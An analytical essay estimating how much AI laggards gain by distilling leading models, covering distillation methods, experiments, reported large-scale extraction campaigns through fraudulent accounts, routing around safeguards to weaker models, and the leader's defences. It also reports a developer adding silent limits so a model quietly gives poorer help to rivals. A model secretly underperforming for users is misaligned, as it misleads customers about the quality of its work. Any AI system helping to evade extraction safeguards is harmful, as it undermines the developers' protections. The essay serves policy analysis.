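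The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 ECI points, gives a rough idea of how much a laggard benefits from using the leader's model. At that rate, a laggard doubles its research effort if the leader's model is 8 points better than its own. If the leader also has ten times the compute, the switch cuts the leader's advantage in research effort from twentyfold to tenfold. With λ at 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, the leader's research then goes four times as fast as the laggard's instead of six times. This probably overstates the laggard's benefit, because the fourfold gain is likely to be an overestimate.

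The benefit will grow as better models add more to research. If 8 points meant a tenfold rise in research effort, using the leader's model would cut the leader's advantage from a hundredfold to tenfold. The remaining tenfold advantage comes from compute, which a better model wouldn't give the laggard. Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest for a rival with about as much compute as the leader, which could overtake the leader by making better use of the same model. The argument also requires the leader to sell its best model while that model is still the best, and a leader that sees the danger may refuse to sell it.

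### The atomic bomb and the copied chip

The Soviet Union twice tried to catch up with American technology by copying it, with very different results. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team followed it closely. The US government had also published a general account of the project in 1945, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that atomic bombs worked.

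Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. Much of the four years it took to match the American bomb went on finding uranium and building the reactors and chemical plants that turned it into plutonium. The stolen design helped little with that work. The Soviet Union succeeded because it had excellent physicists of its own and gave the project's leaders almost anything they asked for.

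Copying American computer chips went much worse. *AI Under Heaven* retells a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War* about a Soviet official who gave engineers a smuggled chip from Texas and told them to "copy it. One-for-one, without any deviations." Miller argues that this approach kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place. Engineers can work out a chip's design by examining it, but making millions with few defects takes very pure materials, precise machines and long experience. American companies also kept improving their chips, so a Soviet copy could be out of date before it reached mass production.

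A bomb design from 1945 could still destroy a city in 1949, but a four-year-old chip was obsolete. A developer trying to match the frontier in AI is in the same position as the Soviet chip engineers, because the frontier keeps advancing. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged the problem in July 2024, saying that China would always be a follower unless it became more original.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the better comparison for a laggard that only has to end the leader's decisive strategic advantage, because the Soviet Union needed only a few working bombs to do that. A human-built AI might likewise end the advantage by protecting its owners' networks and weapons from the leader. But the skill needed to keep the leader out rises as the leader improves.

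## Estimating what laggards gain from training on the leader's outputs

Distillation probably keeps the best Chinese laggards three to six months closer to the frontier than they would otherwise be, or about 4 to 7 ECI points at the frontier's recent rate of progress. This range is rough because nobody seems to have published a comparison of two frontier-sized models, one trained with a rival's outputs and one without. The estimates rest instead on experiments with much smaller student models and on differences in computing power.

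### Four ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that came next in existing text.

Distillation originally meant training the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher's probabilities for the next token are 90% for Canberra, 9% for Sydney and 1% for Melbourne. A student trained on the text alone learns only that the next token was Canberra, while one trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Melbourne.

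A setting called *temperature*, τ, makes the smaller probabilities count for more. If zᵢ is the score for token i, its probability at temperature τ is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ ÷ τ)

At τ = 1 these are the model's normal probabilities. At τ = 2, the three in the example become 70%, 22% and 7%. Writing Pᵢ for the teacher's probabilities and Qᵢ for the student's, both at temperature τ, the quantity that training reduces is

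loss = τ² × Σᵢ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ ÷ Qᵢ)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and training averages the loss over every position in the text. If the student's probabilities at τ = 1 were 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss would be 0.23. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor τ² offsets the smaller adjustments that a high temperature causes. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) set τ to 1 in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* and give this loss the same weight as the ordinary one.

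Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal the information needed to match the models' probabilities. The student and teacher models also have to divide text into the same tokens, or their probabilities don't line up.

Laggards therefore mostly train on what the teacher writes. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher solves problems with known answers, the developer discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer, and the student learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token. Anyone with an ordinary account can collect written answers. Full reasoning traces are harder to get, because the leading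 American companies now hide them or replace them with summaries.

A model's actions are still visible when its reasoning is hidden. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a model working as a programmer usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record every step. A laggard can then run the code to check it and train on whatever works.

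The teacher can also grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria during reinforcement learning. This needs only ordinary access to the teacher, and it works for tasks such as essay writing, where simple code can't check the result. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude supplied scores during a live training run, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts.

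In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies probabilities at every token of it. This gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get from training only on good solutions. The loss usually swaps the two models' places in the formula, becoming Σᵢ Qᵢ × ln(Qᵢ ÷ Pᵢ), which heavily penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability. The student gets feedback on every token instead of the single score per answer a grader gives, but the method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write.

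| Method | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | Teacher's probabilities on existing text | Parameters, or probabilities that sellers rarely provide |
| Training on answers | Teacher's written answers and visible actions | Ordinary |
| Training on reasoning traces | Teacher's full working | Ordinary for open-weight models, more than ordinary for most closed ones |
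| Teacher as grader | Scores for the student's attempts | Ordinary |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | Parameters, or probabilities that sellers rarely provide |

In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call distillation methods *white-box* if they use the teacher's internal workings and *black-box* if they don't. A leader can use white-box methods to make cheaper versions of its own models, and anyone can use them on an open-weight model. A laggard copying a closed leader is usually limited to black-box methods.

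### What small students learn

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment, using its own reasoning model, R1. It prepared about 800,000 training examples and used them to train open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI compares four of the resulting models with R1 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students; MATH, a collection of somewhat easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate-level science questions.

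| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, the largest student scored 91% as high as its teacher, R1, and the smallest scored 36% as high. Even the smallest student did well on MATH, but on GPQA Diamond it scored only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. MATH scores alone would therefore overstate how much a tiny model can learn from R1.

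These scores don't show how much each student gained, because the Qwen models could already solve some of the problems. An *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times gives before-and-after scores for a small DeepSeek model, which rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

DeepSeek probably trained the Qwen students only on R1's written outputs, although Epoch AI describes them as having matched R1's probabilities. R1 and Qwen divide text into different tokens, and training on written examples would have been much simpler than matching probabilities. If DeepSeek did use only text, a rival could cheaply do the same with any teacher that shows its reasoning. The 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at, say, $15 per million.

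In a more recent experiment, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (*The Distillation Game*, 2026) used American commercial models as teachers to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They tested the Llama model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on MATH.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
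| Outputs of Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Outputs of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the improvement came from the teachers' written working. On MATH, questions and final answers alone accounted for about 10 of the 11 to 15 points gained. A model this small apparently learns to set out a two-step calculation much more easily than it learns to solve competition problems.

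The GSM8K result also looks more impressive than it is. A starting score below 1% suggests that the untrained model rarely worked through a problem and finished with an answer in the expected form. Part of the rise may therefore come from using ability the model already had.

Allouah and colleagues also found that the student learned most from full traces, less but still a useful amount from summaries, and generally least from bare answers. They describe the commercial outputs as traces in one place and as summaries in another. The companies that sell these models mostly show customers summaries, so a student could probably make much of this progress without seeing the teacher's full working.

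Distillation can also make a model worse. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained six Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on other models' solutions to MATH problems. Most of the Qwen models then did worse on five mathematics tests than before. Those trained for fewer rounds lost less, which suggests that the training had overwritten some of what they had learned earlier, but the cause isn't settled. Unlike the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, these models could already reason fairly well before the training.

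Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which the students had more to learn. From the BIG-Bench Hard collection, they chose 15 puzzles and language exercises on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Distillation helped on most of them. It did not help reliably on three further tasks, where the gap was 20 to 30 points.

This fits Lambert's description of how AI developers benefit from distillation. A company that hasn't built its own training for a skill can improve very quickly by distilling the model that is best at it, but gains much less elsewhere. In early 2026, Claude was especially valuable to distill for agent tasks because no other model was as good at them. Lambert expected that advantage to fade within months, as it had in mathematics, where many models are now good enough to distill.

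Much distillation also isn't an attempt to catch up with the frontier. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records. Reuters found wide use of American models' outputs to make small, specialised models that are cheap to run, for example in factories. Such models can keep selected skills, but Reuters concluded that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

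### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Researchers have often found that a student model can't make good use of a teacher's outputs if the teacher is too far ahead, a problem they call the *capacity gap*. A laggard may therefore learn more from a less capable teacher than from the most capable one.

Huang and colleagues trained a student with 0.4 billion parameters from scratch, using teachers with 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion. They measured how well the student predicted new text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The student scored 0.896 without a teacher. Its best score was 0.871, with teachers of 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters. The largest teacher helped slightly less, giving a score of 0.873.

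Huang and colleagues then changed the student so that the result of its calculation for each token fed into its calculation for the next. This increased its parameter count by only about 3%. The new student improved from 0.860 with the smallest teacher to 0.851 with the larger ones, and didn't get worse as the teachers grew. The capacity gap may therefore depend on the student's design as well as its size. The differences are tiny, though, and Huang and colleagues do not claim they are statistically significant.

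Cao and colleagues think a teacher has to balance solving problems correctly with solving them in a way the student can imitate. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the GSM8K problems, then tested it on the full set.

| Teacher's parameters | Student's score after easy problems | Student's score after hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.8% | 39.4% |
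| 3 billion | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| 7 billion | 43.2% | 42.4% |

For easy problems, the mid-sized teacher was best, because all three teachers solved most of them and the largest one's solutions were harder to imitate. For hard problems, the largest teacher was slightly ahead. Cao and colleagues therefore train students on easy problems with weak teachers first, then move to harder problems and stronger teachers. They report that this consistently beats ordinary distillation.

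The experiments by Allouah and colleagues show a similar pattern. One of their teachers was an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which solved 87% of the GSM8K problems and 62% of the MATH problems. After training on its outputs, the Llama student solved about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. The student did slightly worse on GSM8K with every commercial teacher, though these were much stronger, and did better on MATH only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because the open-weight teacher provided its full working and the commercial models probably provided summaries.

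Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the capacity gap exists but think earlier studies exaggerated its practical importance. Those studies often kept only the problems that both the weak and the strong teacher had solved. This fairly tests how well each teacher explains, but it removes one of the strong teacher's main advantages, its ability to solve more problems, including harder ones. Some also used students larger than their teachers.

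When Kajitsuka and colleagues dropped these restrictions and compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one, distillation helped on 11 of the 15 tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students still learned more from the weaker teacher, a sign of a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that writes long traces with one of the same size that writes short ones, they found such signs on only two of the ten tasks where distillation helped. Where one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students were at least as good as the other teacher's.

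The stronger teacher's advantage came mostly from producing more correct solutions, 1.3 to 1.8 times as many on two tasks. The advantage largely disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. These results are tentative because each task had only about 100 test questions and most of the experiments were run once.

The capacity gap is probably a minor obstacle for today's strongest laggards, because their models are far larger than the students in these experiments and only 8 to 10 ECI points behind the leader. The gap could matter more if the leader pulled far ahead. Even then, a laggard that still had access to the leader's smaller or older models might learn from those first, as Cao and colleagues' method suggests.

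### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In July 2026, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. According to AI Under Heaven, The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese news outlet LatePost gave a different reason, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that copying Claude "will, at best, allow us to continually close the gap" and that it would be difficult to get ahead that way.

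His claim holds mathematically for pure imitation, because the distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A perfect student therefore copies its teacher, including its mistakes. Developers can get around this limit in several ways, but each has a drawback.

The cheapest way to train a student model that outperforms its teacher is to select the teacher's best work. Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem of a certain type. A developer that asks for three independent solutions to each problem will get at least one correct solution for about 94% of them (1 − 0.4³). A student that learned well from the correct solutions could become more reliable than its teacher. But the developer needs a way to recognise correct solutions, and the student gets none for problems that the teacher never solves.

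Reinforcement learning can take the student further, because a student that learns from its own successes no longer needs the teacher to know the answer. Distillation is still useful preparation, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs a thousand attempts, on average, to produce one success to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to 30%, it needs about three. This could save a lot of computing, since American developers now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

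That saving ends once the student approaches the teacher's level. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning the student must generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute, and that another model's answers can't replace them. So from that point on, copying no longer reduces the compute a laggard needs to improve, and it has fewer chips than the leader. This is a better argument for Zhang's position than the mathematics of imitation. A student can pass its teacher, but a laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute will struggle to pass a leader that keeps improving.

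Learning from several teachers could help a little. If one leading model scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 90, a student that reached 90% of the better score in each subject would get 81 in both. Its average would be higher than either teacher's average of 80, even though it would score below the better teacher in each subject. In practice, combining teachers may not work this well. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

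His own example of a student passing its teacher is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For a time, probably around version 3.5, the medium-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. This is a single case recalled by an outsider. Unlike a laggard copying a rival's newest model, Anthropic owned both models, so it could use white-box methods, and it could add newer techniques that the older teacher lacked.

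ByteDance's experience is some evidence that distillation matters. Zhang acknowledged that the company was falling behind because it did without distillation. But AI Under Heaven notes that ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, so it isn't clear how much the new rule changed or how much it explains why the company is behind.

The ceiling might disappear if a laggard could copy the leader's skill at AI research. AI Under Heaven suggests that a Chinese developer that distilled a self-improving American model would never need to copy again. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese companies are more doubtful, because self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have built.

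### How many months distillation is worth

Epoch AI estimated how much compute the Qwen students saved by distilling from R1. Without distillation, they would have needed several times more compute in the main phase of training to reach the same ability, judging by GPQA Diamond, or more than a hundred times more, judging by MATH. The large difference between these estimates suggests that neither test is a good guide to how distillation affects a model's general ability.

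Epoch AI also looked for cases where a model had kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are noticeably weaker on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

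Epoch AI concluded from this that distillation could cut the compute a laggard needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It called this a weak guess, partly because Olmo 3 needed less training text while the mini models needed fewer parameters, and it's unclear how either saving translates into total compute. If "several-fold" means three to six times, the saving is worth 7 to 12 ECI points at 4.5 points per doubling of compute, or about 6 to 10 months of progress.

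The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, started from a lead of about 13 months, which is what 16 times as much compute should give the top American developers. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that distillation recovers half of this lead, or 6.5 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so recovering half the lead is equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold saving in compute. This is in the middle of the range just used for Epoch AI's estimate.

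IFP based its estimate partly on the same R1 experiments as Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Those experiments involved small student models and tests in mathematics and science, where distillation works unusually well.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times article gives the present lag as three to six months, which implies a benefit of slightly less than another three to six. The article doesn't explain how he reached his estimate, which may not be independent of IFP's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a similar figure, saying the lag would grow to about nine months, from three to six, if American companies succeed in restricting distillation. It discusses this together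 with tighter chip controls, so the effect of distillation alone is hard to judge.

| Estimate | Months gained | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, taking "several-fold" as three to six | 6 to 10 | 7 to 12 |
| IFP, as summarised by ChinaTalk | 6.5 | 8 |
| Khan, in the Hindustan Times | just under 3 to 6 | up to about 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 | 4 to 7 |

Lambert thinks distillation from American models helps Chinese developers less than most people assume. He wouldn't call it a crucial factor in what they achieve after the main phase of training. He gives no figure for its effect and doubts that anyone could easily express it in months. He considered DeepSeek's known use of Claude too small to matter, but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. That could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion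 tokens for a comparable stage of training, but turning so much text into a better model is a research problem.

Lambert has more direct experience training such models than the others, but he was responding to Anthropic's first accusations in February 2026. In September Anthropic reported campaigns against Claude that were more than ten times as large. But the amount of text isn't a good measure of its value, so the larger figure doesn't prove him wrong.

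The estimated gain from distillation is hard to reconcile with the other benefits of following. IFP's calculation puts the Chinese developers 6.5 months behind after distillation, which is close to the measured lag. If distillation explains the whole difference between the lag predicted from compute and the observed lag, it leaves nothing for leaked ideas or skipped experiments to explain. ChinaTalk also mentions other savings, such as buying training data a few months after the leader for a fraction of the original price.

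By the rough calculation given earlier, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute, using only leaked and published ideas, would be 11 to 13 points behind. The measured gap is 8 to 10 points, so distillation and the laggards' own inventions would together account for only 1 to 5 points. The calculation is very uncertain, but it is a reason to prefer Khan's range to the higher estimates. The lower end of that range, about three months or 4 points, is the safer figure when the gain from leaked ideas is counted separately.

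Most of the estimates also measure something broader than the value of the leader's outputs. A laggard that lost access to Claude and GPT could still learn from another developer's open-weight model or from a larger model of its own. The leader also gains from distilling its own models. Only the benefit that the laggard couldn't get elsewhere and the leader doesn't share narrows the gap.

### If the leader speeds up

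If distillation saves the laggard a fixed proportion of its compute, it adds a fixed number of points, however fast the leader is moving. At the frontier's recent speed, 4 to 7 points are worth about three to six months. If self-improvement raised the leader's speed to 30 points a year, the same gain would be worth only about two or three months.

The gain may not be fixed, however. A more capable leader offers more to copy, and Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation was most reliable when the teacher was far ahead at a task. But a wide capacity gap may make the best outputs harder to learn from, and the gain could also shrink because laggards have to do more of the work themselves as reinforcement learning becomes more important. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by training the same large student on outputs from teachers 5, 10 and 20 ECI points ahead of it and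 measuring its progress on private tests.

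## Judging whether the leader can stop the copying

A leader can make copying slower and more expensive, but nobody has yet shown that this sets the laggards back. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had cut the data copiers take from Claude by 90 to 99%. The laggards will probably lose much less than the 4 to 7 ECI points they seem to gain from distillation, because a few percent of the earlier volume is still a lot of text, and they can also copy other companies' models.

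### What the companies allege

Most of the public evidence about the 2026 campaigns comes from American developers, who compete with the firms they accuse. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. In a June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba.

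The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger counts for five firms.

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

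These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times puts the total at more than 180 million in five months. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax in September but gave no counts. The periods differ too much to rank the firms by their totals. For example, DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek made over three times as many exchanges a day in the period counted.

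Many of the exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and kept some of them for training. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software, so part of its gain was research help.

Other American developers report similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Outsiders can't check who was behind these campaigns, because the developers hold the account records.

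The accused firms have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. The US Commerce Department raised the matter with Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. The Straits Times reported that they made no concrete commitments.

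### Hiding the reasoning and blocking accounts

Anthropic mainly defends reasoning traces, which copiers value more than final answers. It replaces the traces with summaries and has restricted how customers can edit or reuse conversations containing the encrypted originals. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage *classifier*, a program that flags likely extraction attempts. Anthropic also bans persistent offenders, limits their use and charges them for requests it blocks.

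Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) bases the claimed cut of 90 to 99% on "early evidence". The cut is in reasoning tokens, and copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Customers still receive answers, summaries and a record of the model's actions, and a laggard can train on all of these.

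Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If the remaining copiers are the ones it is worst at noticing, the true reduction is smaller than the measured one. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the result rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

Even a 99% cut may leave copiers enough data to be useful. Lambert's figure of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns works out to between 9,000 and 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that size, the 190 million exchanges in the September report contained roughly 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 20 billion to 50 billion, at least as much as Olmo 3's developers used. This comparison overstates what each copier would get, because the copiers would have to share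 what was left and much of the original traffic wasn't training data. But Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Blocking requests also harms legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean almost 1,000 mistakes per million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer did nothing wrong and received no answer. Clubic reports that several developers had to rewrite software that relied on the old rules.

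According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue. If its training compute fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose 0.3 to 0.5 ECI points, at the earlier rate of 4.5 points per doubling of compute. Blocking therefore improves the leader's position if it removes more than about a tenth of what the laggards gain from distillation. That is a low threshold, although the loss would grow over time if the missing revenue would have paid for chips that earned more revenue.

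### Choosing the customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it can require the holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity. Stricter checks would put off some legitimate customers and wouldn't prevent resale. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. To stop that, a developer would have to control how its customers and the services they use to reach the model handle the answers.

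Developers also can't see everything their models are used for. Many customers reach Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, which promises not to share their requests or the replies with the model's developer. CNAS explains that the cloud company can then see signs of distillation that the developer can't. But the cloud company has less reason to act, because it profits from many developers' models and doesn't need any one of them to stay ahead. More sharing would improve detection but reduce customers' privacy.

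The leader can also sell the model but make it worse at the work that would most help a rival. In June Anthropic announced hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, aimed at people using it to develop competing models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

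These limits matter because a laggard can use the leader's model to do AI research without training on its outputs. Blocking distillation doesn't prevent this, but having the model quietly give poor help with AI research makes it harder. Doing so also reduces trust, because a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model failed or Anthropic limited it. The limits could affect university researchers too, since they may need the same help as a rival developer.

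### Selling the best model or keeping it back

Selling access pays for the leader's growth, but every sale also produces text that a laggard might train on. Copiers also move quickly. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So a leader that releases each model as soon as it is ready has almost no time before copiers can collect the model's outputs.

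Keeping the best model internal prevents rivals from distilling it while the secrecy lasts. Anthropic reports no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But the lost revenue can be enormous. A developer that lost half its revenue, and cut its training compute in proportion, would lose 4.5 ECI points, about as much as the laggards would lose without distillation.

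Selling only an older model is a cheaper compromise. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and sells the model it had six months ago, which is 7.5 points weaker than its best. A laggard 8 to 10 points behind the leader's best model is then only 0.5 to 2.5 points behind the one it can buy. It could still copy particular skills, but it could gain little general ability that way. If self-improvement doubled the leader's speed, a three-month delay would create the same 7.5-point gap.

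No American developer could currently stop the copying alone by withholding its newest model. The top three models in Epoch AI's September ranking were within 4 points of each other, so if one developer sold only a six-month-old model, its customers could get a better one from a competitor. If only the maker of the top model withheld it, laggards could learn from the runner-up, which scored 2 points lower.

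Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because safeguards spoiled the results. It says Z.ai then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff judged to be weaker. The Tribune reports that the US government's AI testing centre later assessed the resulting model, GLM-5.3, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but Z.ai still got a strong model, partly through its own work and perhaps partly by copying the other two models.

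The leader has more reason to keep its best model secret if it has a big lead over everyone or can make money another way. Without a close competitor, it can sell an older model and keep most of its customers. And if its best model is most valuable for doing research, the leader may prefer to use its chips to run copies for itself. Secrecy therefore becomes more attractive as self-improvement gets stronger.

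Withholding a model doesn't stop leaks through staff and rumours. Text that laggards have already collected from the model also stays useful until their own models overtake it. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills, others can freely distill from that developer's model. Many Chinese developers' models are open-weight, so the leader can't withdraw them.

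Secrecy also gives rivals more reason to steal the model's parameters, because theft is one of the few ways left to get a model from a leader that sells nothing. Developers already spend heavily on computer security and on programmes to detect disloyal staff, though CNAS notes that these measures don't prevent distillation through ordinary access. Protecting against theft may mean giving fewer of the leader's own researchers access to the parameters, which would slow their work.

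### What governments have done

So far, the US government has supported the developers mostly with warnings. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy concluded in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The office promised help for companies defending themselves and measures to hold the copiers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that, according to CNAS, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter the practice.

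In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when distillation crossed the line into theft, sanctions would be "on the table", as would adding firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited by Reuters in The Straits Times.

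The strongest recent measure restricts access to chips. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November, as Trump prepared to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced rules against chip smuggling and the use of overseas data centres by Chinese companies. Exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) adds that data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China.

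Chip controls and defences against distillation strengthen each other. A laggard that loses access to the leader's outputs needs more compute to learn the same skills by trial and error, and a laggard short of chips gains more from copying. If the US restricts only chips or only copying, Chinese developers can partly make up for the loss with the one they still have. Anthropic adds that collecting and using the outputs on a large scale also takes advanced chips.

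The November talks produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures days earlier. China's account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. Trump suggested in an interview that the US might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The chip rules may therefore be as temporary as Anthropic's technical defences.

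### What the law forbids

Training a model on another model's outputs is not in itself illegal, but some ways of getting the outputs may be. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the American laws a developer might use.

Copyright offers little help. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and US law protects AI-generated text only if a person contributed enough of the authorship. Patents don't fit well either, because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.

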